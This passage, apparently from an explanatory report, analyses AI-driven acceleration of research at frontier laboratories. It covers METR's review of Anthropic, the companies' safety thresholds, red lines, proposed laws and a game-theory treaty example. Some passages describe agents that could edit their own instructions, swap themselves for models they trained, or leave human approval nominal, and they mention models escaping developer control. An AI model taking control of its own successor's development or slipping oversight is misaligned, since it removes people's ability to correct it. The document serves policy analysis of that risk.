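METR limits the estimate to well-specified tasks. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that these are tasks a program or a language model can grade, and that progress on messier work may have been slower. However, METR's staff had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so they were probably not looking to confirm an existing belief. They still disagreed with each other after seeing the data.

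### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR was confident that Anthropic's training compute had not begun to grow faster. Compute was still growing, but steady growth was already part of the earlier trend and doesn't readily explain the acceleration. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026 and a smaller share in late 2025, when other causes probably mattered a great deal.

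The 80% is AI's share of the acceleration, not of total progress. If Anthropic's pace has risen from 1 to 2, the acceleration is 1, and AI contributes 0.8 of it. Without that contribution the pace would be 1.2, so the added help from AI multiplies Anthropic's speed by 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.7. The multiplier is different at the ends of METR's range.

| Present pace | Pace without AI's added help | Speed-up from that help |
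|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 times |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 times |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 times |

These figures are relative to an earlier pace that already included Claude's help in 2024 and 2025, so the speed-up compared with using no AI at all would be larger.

Employees told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assisting people. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described signs that this might change soon. AI assisting people in this way is recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, but not in Anthropic's stricter sense.

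A speed-up of 1.7 would still make the exception for internal use very large. In an earlier example, a rival that had to use Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5 fell 1.2 months behind over a year. If AI's added help multiplies a laboratory's pace by 1.7, that laboratory does more than 20 months' work in the time a laboratory without the help does 12. The gap between Anthropic and its rivals would be smaller because they have good models too, but access rules for customers do not reduce how much Anthropic's own work speeds up.

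### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's text. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR admitted that the public has to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

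Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons are plausible. Anthropic had also mixed safety and commercial reasons when it restricted Fable 5. In both cases, Anthropic decides how much secrecy safety requires and also benefits from that secrecy.

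The redactions weaken METR's conclusion about the future the most. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more details, and was not confident in the result. Anthropic redacted those details, so other researchers can't check whether METR missed a constraint. Thezvi, who praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation at all, endorsed a proposal for Congress to subpoena the full version.

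METR's independence also has limits. It takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's contribution. METR acknowledged that it might lose future access to companies if it criticized redactions. Other critics faulted Anthropic for speeding up its research while its chief executive called on the industry to slow down.

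### Whether the feedback sustains itself

A company can double its pace without starting a process that keeps accelerating. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback was still too weak to sustain acceleration. They put the gain in research productivity at about 9% per point on the Epoch index, below the 15% needed.

For example, each new point might take 15% more research effort than the last because researchers have already made the easier discoveries. If AI makes research only 9% more productive per point, and the number of researchers and chips stays fixed, each point takes about 5.5% longer than the one before, and the eleventh takes 71% longer than the first. If AI made research 20% more productive per point, the eleventh would take 35% less time than the first. At 15%, every point would take the same amount of time.

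METR's result doesn't refute this estimate, because Anthropic was adding computing power throughout the period, which can keep progress fast even if the feedback from AI is too weak to do so alone. But METR saw newer and stronger internal models, while Cunningham and colleagues relied on speed-ups that engineers had reported. And if problems keep getting harder, doubling the pace of progress would require research productivity to more than double, unless other inputs made up the difference. The new evidence therefore makes it more likely that the gap between 9% and 15% is closing, but doesn't show that it has closed.

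An experiment from July suggests that AI was still weak at parts of research other than engineering. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar results on one of the papers.

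Two papers are a very small sample, and both companies have since released stronger models. The distinction between engineering and research judgment still fits what Anthropic's staff told METR. It also affects how far the feedback can go. If agents do all the engineering and people make all the decisions about what to study, engineering eventually takes almost no time, and the pace of research then depends on how quickly people decide and how much computing they have for experiments. For the acceleration to continue, agents would have to get better at those decisions too.

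### The companies' own thresholds

Both companies have policies that set a level of AI-driven research at which they must do more to keep their models safe. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect is equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can do the work of a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets the company produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is an advance like that from o1 to o3 in about four weeks.

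At the High threshold, the framework requires strong security, mainly to prevent theft of the model, but doesn't stop OpenAI's researchers from using the model to build the next one. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The framework therefore limits internal use only after OpenAI judges that AI has sped up development about fivefold or can replace the company's best scientists.

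Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a lower threshold for speed, called "dramatic acceleration". The 2025 version defined this as making two years of progress in one, at the average pace from early 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic estimated that effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, had grown about 35-fold a year in that period, so two years of progress in one would mean growth of about 1,000-fold. Crossing the threshold would have required much stronger security and a written case that the company had dealt with the risks of misaligned models.

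By August 2026 the speedup AI gave Anthropic's research was close enough to twofold for small differences to matter. Anthropic stated in its public risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). It was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

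METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. After reading the November assessment, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic appeared to have already passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In its share-offering documents, Anthropic warned investors only that it might soon meet its threshold.

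Who is right could depend on the baseline. METR measured the acceleration against March 2024 to October 2025, when AI was already helping with research. The answer also depends on whether the threshold counts the whole increase in pace or only AI's contribution. By the arithmetic above, a doubling of the overall pace corresponds to a speed-up of only 1.7 times from AI's added help. McCandlish promised a company report on where Anthropic stands against its policy.

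Crossing the threshold would not oblige Anthropic to stop using its models internally. When the company rewrote the policy in February 2026, it dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic set a similar condition in June, saying it would slow down or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same. The rewritten policy relies more on published risk reports and plans for improving safety. Outsiders can examine these, as METR did in its review, but an unfavorable finding doesn't automatically change what Anthropic's researchers may do.

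### Howard's counter-proposal

In June 2026, Jeremy Howard proposed the opposite of the restriction on Fable 5. The laboratory with the best model would stop using it for frontier development but let everyone else use it for that purpose. It would still earn money from the model but could no longer use it to extend its lead.

Suppose that a laboratory is six months ahead and that its model makes research 20% faster. If only the leader uses the model, it does 14.4 months' worth of work in a year while its rivals do 12, and the lead grows to 8.4 months. Under Howard's rule, the rivals do 14.4 and the leader does 12, so the lead shrinks to 3.6 months after a year and disappears after two and a half. If the model doubles the pace of research and only the leader uses it, the lead grows to 18 months in a year. Under Howard's rule, it disappears in six months.

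One objection to Howard's rule is that other laboratories can't be trusted with the model, which was Anthropic's stated worry when it restricted Fable 5. The rule would help careless developers as well as careful ones, and it would hold back a leader that may be more careful than any of them. It could also speed up the whole field, since many laboratories would gain an assistant that only one had before.

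Howard had answered a version of this objection in his 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, arguing that restricting powerful models to a few organizations creates a dangerous concentration of power, and that those organizations can't be trusted to keep it safely. Wide access lets many more people study the models and build defenses. This argument is persuasive for software flaws, because thousands of maintainers can fix their own programs, but less so for a race to build self-improving systems, in which one careless developer might cause harm that the others can't repair. But the objection also depends on the leading company being trustworthy, and that company has the most to gain if people assume it is.

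The rule would be hard to keep in force. Once a rival overtook the leader, the rival would have to stop using its own best model too, and it might refuse. Each laboratory would also have to let competitors send it their training code, or find another way to give them access without learning their secrets. A willing company could enforce much of the restriction on itself by using something like OpenAI's Control Room to refuse model calls from any job that trains a frontier model. To prove to outsiders that no job was exempt, it would have to give them the kind of access METR had at Anthropic, and probably more, since Anthropic withdrew the one check that would have shown how it divided its computing power.

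## Proposed laws and red lines on self-improvement

Unlike Howard's rule, which would bind only laboratories that agreed to it, a law or treaty could bind every laboratory and cover internal research. But the drafters would have to define the forbidden act more precisely than most campaigners have.

### Red lines and open letters

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings about catastrophic risks. They agreed on five red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". They said this included building new systems of similar or greater ability.

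The words "be able to" make this a limit on what a system can do, even if it never does it. Codex can already edit a file that holds its own instructions, so a developer might breach the rule just by leaving that file unprotected. It is also unclear whether a person must approve a whole run or every change. Zhang and colleagues approved the Darwin Gödel Machine run, but nobody approved each of its 80 attempts at a rewrite. The rule permits most of the experiments of 2025 if approving the whole run is enough, but forbids them if every change needs approval.

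To enforce the red lines, the scientists wanted governments to register models and training runs above a certain size, and to have ways to stop people from distributing and running dangerous models. Cutting off an API would be one such way. But a government learns from a register only that a model exists, and an agent can rewrite its scaffold without a training run that could be registered.

*A Narrow Path*, a plan that the campaign group ControlAI published later in 2024, goes further. It proposes to hold off superintelligence for 20 years, partly by banning AIs from improving AIs, even with human approval. Read literally, the ban covers an engineer who uses a model to tidy up training code, which is now everyday work at every large laboratory. The plan relies on developer licences and limits on computing power, so the regulator would monitor data centres more than API traffic. The regulator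 could then detect a large training run, but would need access to the company's code and records to find out whether a person or a model had designed it.

The signatories of the July 2026 "Pacing the Frontier" letter asked for much less. Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that more than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies signed it. They called on the government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted governments to be able to slow automated research later, but the letter proposed no prohibitions. Part of the work would be finding out how to detect a breach of any future limits.

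Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, identify three claims behind the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be seriously risky, and that an option to slow down is a good way to deal with the risk. Someone could accept the first two but reject the third, for example because they expect a slowdown to help a less careful country.

In September, 22 political leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of Finland's office. They asked companies for mandatory testing before deployment, asked governments to adopt common standards and share reports of serious incidents, and asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and verify compliance. They did not mention self-improvement or restrictions on access to models. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI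 υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that the organizers chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause.

The call isn't binding and sets no technical thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* points out, and the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. Testing before deployment would also come late for self-improvement, because a laboratory can use a model to build the next one for months before deploying the first to customers, or without ever deploying it.

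The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, welcomed the call but wanted more. In *We must pressure AI companies*, its policy director, Brakel (2026), repeated UN human rights chief Volker Türk's request that countries press companies to "immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement" until research has made it safe. The request is aimed at the laboratories' own work. Brakel didn't define the practice or say what evidence of safety would end the limit. To detect breaches, he proposed investing in hardware verification (ways to check what AI chips are doing) so that the United States and China could eventually trust an agreement.

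AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, thought a new global agreement was the wrong priority. *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, a news agency report on cash.ch, reports its director, Matthias Spielkamp, as saying that negotiations would take years while companies carried on. He would rather see the EU and the United States enforce existing laws, including those against computer attacks, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. Such enforcement could well deter another break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but it would do little about a laboratory that automated its research without breaking into other systems.

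### Two jobs at a laboratory

A rule against self-improvement needs a way to distinguish it from routine AI development. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American nonprofit, began a project on this in 2026 with support from the Future of Life Institute. IST's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* uses a three-part definition: an AI system improves its own architecture, training process or code; the change makes it meaningfully more capable; and the improved version then makes further improvements. The project aims to set thresholds for action, because there is no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring or a pause. *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Krystal Jackson, who directs IST's research on AI security, examines which configurations of systems and people call for stronger safeguards.

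Suppose an engineer at a laboratory asks an agent to speed up the code that feeds data into training, then reads the agent's edit, runs the tests and accepts it. IST's definition treats this as routine development. The edit slightly improves the training process, but the agent itself will benefit only if somebody trains a new model with the faster code and puts that model in its place.

But "meaningfully more capable" is hard to apply to one edit at a time. Suppose that each accepted edit makes research 0.01% faster. No sensible threshold would catch it. Seven thousand such edits, however, would multiply the pace by

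$$1.0001^{7000} \approx 2.0.$$

A rule would have to be based on the combined effect of the company's edits, which only the company has the records to work out.

In the other job, a researcher gives an agent a small model to train and eight hours on a cluster overnight. The agent changes a training setting, trains the model for 20 minutes, keeps the change if the error falls, and tries something else. In the morning, after up to 24 experiments, the researcher decides which changes to use. Work like this is already common. An OpenAI employee told Scribner, for *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (2026), that the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running experiments under human direction.

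The agent made many decisions by itself overnight, but its own weights and scaffold stayed the same, so the improved system did not carry out the next round. The setup could meet all three parts of IST's definition before anyone came back to work if the researcher made a small change and let the agent replace itself with any better model it trained, or add its discoveries to its own instructions.

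*AI開発の進化なのに人類滅亡にもつながり得る「再帰的自己改善」とは* (2026), an explainer from the Japanese technology site @IT, uses a more gradual scale of autonomy. At stage one, people set the goals and apply the changes, with help from AI. At stage two, AI automates a whole cycle of hypotheses, experiments and evaluation. At stage three, it also decides what to develop next, and the improved AI continues the work. The site's example of stage two is an Anthropic experiment in which nine copies of Claude spent five days on alignment research. People chose the problem and the method of evaluation, and Claude designed the individual experiments.

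| Rule or definition | Engineer accepts an agent's edit | Agent runs experiments overnight |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing red line | Allowed, since a person approved the edit | Allowed while the trained model is much weaker than the agent; otherwise it depends on what approval means |
| *A Narrow Path*, read literally | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| IST's definition | Routine development | Routine until the improved system does the next round |
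| @IT's scale | Stage one | Stage two |

An inspector could check the overnight job fairly easily by looking at the agent's permissions, particularly whether it can change its own files or switch to a model it has trained. It is harder to check whether the person in charge is really deciding anything. If 500 agents each run 24 experiments, the laboratory has 12,000 results in the morning, which would take 400 hours to read at two minutes each. The staff would presumably ask another agent for a summary and approve what it recommended, while formally remaining in charge.

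### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, who had criticized the hidden safeguard on Fable 5 in June, was working at OpenAI by November. That month he argued in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that the debate had confused weak recursion with strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself. For example, smiths used iron tools to make iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways. Strong recursion requires a technology that can plan and carry out the development of its successor by itself, which Ball believes has never happened.

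He supports laws against giving AI practical control over the development of its successors, but opposes a ban on using AI as an input to AI research. He thought METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast was good evidence of weak recursion but almost no evidence of strong recursion. METR had measured progress on well-specified tasks, and he suspected that people usually specified them. He also noted that companies had enormously increased the computing they use to run models, as distinct from training them, and that their research agents depend on it. If that increase explains the acceleration, the acceleration is limited by how much more computing the companies can buy.

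His main argument against a ban is that it would also block useful work. The same abilities that could help someone make a dangerous chemical could help to find new materials and medicines. The software flaws that a model finds already exist, and a hostile government may already know about them. Laboratories also rely on AI for safety work, including monitoring agents, securing their networks and studying how models work inside. A ban on AI-assisted research would stop much of that too.

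Ball's employer would have a lot to lose from such a ban. He says the post reflects only his own views, and the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. But readers have reason to check his claim that there is little sign of strong recursion, since outsiders see only what OpenAI and its competitors publish. He does not oppose regulation in general. In February, in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, he opposed binding safety and security standards for the time being because he doubted that policymakers could design them well. By November he wanted to require the largest companies to admit outside evaluators to their development teams, disclose worrying incidents, maintain strong security and undergo audits.

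Supporters of limits reply that weaker recursion turns into strong recursion. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said in CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that development speeds up as AI does more of it, because AI works much faster than people. He cited Anthropic's own charts as evidence that research was approaching full autonomy. IST similarly expects self-improvement to come from many compounding changes rather than one breakthrough. If so, it would be unclear when a law that applies only to strong recursion should take effect, and a company under pressure would have an incentive to claim that its staff were still in control.

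John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, gave CityNews a calmer account, closer to Ball's. He said people have for years used each generation of models to help write the code for the next, and that attempts to have AI train better AI had produced minor improvements rather than creative leaps. That experience is evidence against treating every use of AI in research as the start of a runaway process, though it doesn't settle what stronger models will do.

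Both sides would forbid a laboratory from handing over control of its research, but they disagree about whether regulators could recognize the handover in time to stop it. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, gives some support to each side. It found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. It also found that laboratories do not systematically report how much of their research is automated, how much computing AI-directed experiments use, or how many improvements originated with a model. A regulator would need figures like these to enforce even the narrow ban that Ball accepts.

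In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a companion proposal from the Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues seek an option between a broad ban and waiting. They would first define thresholds at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing models. They want any rule to target only work that could do serious and irreversible harm, without putting careful laboratories at a disadvantage. This approach would not affect the engineer in the earlier example. It would also avoid Ball's objection about safety research, except where that research also makes models more capable, which he acknowledges can happen with research into how models work.

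### What existing laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, directly addresses developers' internal use of their models. It applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from their own use of their models. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million.

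The law doesn't forbid self-improvement or require a company to limit it. It defines catastrophic risk by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from causes that include a model escaping its developer's control. A company could use AI to double the pace of its research and would not have to report this unless its own assessment linked the speed-up to such an outcome. The company also sets its own thresholds.

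New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law, including on internal use, but gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report most safety incidents. An earlier version would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law omits that ban, which was not about models improving models.

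The EU's AI Act places stricter duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which it presumes of any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. They must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act's preamble lists something close to self-improvement, models copying themselves or training other models, as a possible source of systemic risk. But the duties mainly concern models on the European market, and the preamble largely exempts a model that a company uses only for internal processes. Under a code of practice that most of the leading developers signed, they should consider automated AI research when they assess a model, but they decide for themselves how much is acceptable.

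All three laws therefore depend on the companies' own judgment of how much risk to accept. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepted in a September essay that this might not be enough. According to *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (Kumari, 2026), he thought that company policies such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework might eventually have to become widely mandated standards, involving outside auditors, governments or international bodies. Legislators would then have to choose a threshold, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's differ widely.

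### Bills in Congress

Two proposals from September 2026 would go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23 and 24. It would permanently ban systems that exceed human cognitive ability or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also temporarily restrict systems trained with at least $10^{25}$ operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Until a new federal department set safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was not already released.

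Casar said the bill would halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans", according to a press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The bill would do this by stopping nearly all frontier development, whether by people or agents. The engineer could still accept the agent's edit but could not use the faster code to train a covered model. The overnight agent could continue if its small model stayed below the threshold.

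Scaffold improvement might escape the pause. A common estimate of training compute is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and $D$ is the number of tokens in its training data. The Qwen model in the Mendel Gödel Machine experiment uses about 3 billion parameters per token. If its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, as it did the earlier Qwen3 models, the total is about $6.5 \times 10^{23}$ operations, one-fifteenth of the bill's threshold. An agent could go on rewriting the scaffold around that model. For a larger model, the answer would depend on whether a new prompt or tool counts as modifying the system. If it does, the pause would also stop a shop from changing the instructions of its customer-service bot.

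The bill's penalties include up to 20 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill but that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Both versions of the bill went to committee. President Trump's administration had rejected mandatory licensing of new models.

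Representative Ro Khanna, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, plans to introduce a Human Control Over AI Act that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and would add criminal penalties (Stan, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, 2026). Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) also describes the ban as temporary. Khanna told NBC that by self-improving AI he meant "AI that can train itself", and that nobody could yet build it. This is close to what Ball calls strong recursion, so on Khanna's description neither the engineer nor the researcher would be breaking the law.

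Neither proposal would make a provider check what its customers' agents are doing through an API. The Sanders–Casar bill would require federal approval to release a new model but would not otherwise control access. The House's January bill on remote access comes closest to regulating access, but like the June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it addresses access by foreigners rather than self-improvement.

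### A treaty and the problem of a rival

Khanna also wanted a verifiable treaty with China, with some monitoring of the leading laboratories. In IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*, he argues that Beijing has its own reasons to agree, since a more closed society has more to fear from losing control of AI.

Whether a country or company should hold back depends partly on what it expects a rival to do. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, analyzes this choice with game theory and argues that people still lack clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes. An example, with invented numbers that are not Conitzer's, shows why verification matters. Two developers each decide whether to start a self-improving process. If at least one starts, there is a 10% chance of a disaster in which each loses 100. If there is no disaster, a developer that starts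 alone gains 10, and if both start, each gains 5.

| | Rival holds back | Rival starts |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Start | −1 | −5.5 |

If the rival holds back, starting is a mistake. If the rival starts, the disaster may happen anyway, so it is better to start too and have a chance of the gain. A developer that thinks its rival will start with probability $s$ does better by starting when

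$$-1 - 4.5s > -10s,$$

which is when $s$ is above about 18%. Both developers would prefer that neither started, but a fairly small suspicion is enough to make each of them go ahead. Inspections that brought the suspicion below 18% would make the agreement hold without any punishment.

The result depends on the assumption that a second developer adds no danger. If each process carried an independent 10% risk, running both would carry a 19% chance of disaster, and starting alongside a rival would have a payoff of about −15 instead of −5.5. Holding back would then be better whatever the rival did. People who think one reckless laboratory makes caution pointless are in effect assuming that the risks overlap almost completely.

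Verification would also work better for some kinds of self-improvement than for others. A frontier training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, which inspectors or monitoring devices in a data centre could plausibly detect. An agent that tests new versions of its scaffold makes ordinary model calls on chips that may be serving customers at the same time. Inspectors would need to see the laboratory's internal records to distinguish these tests from customer use, and Anthropic had been unwilling to publish much of what METR learned from the company's records.
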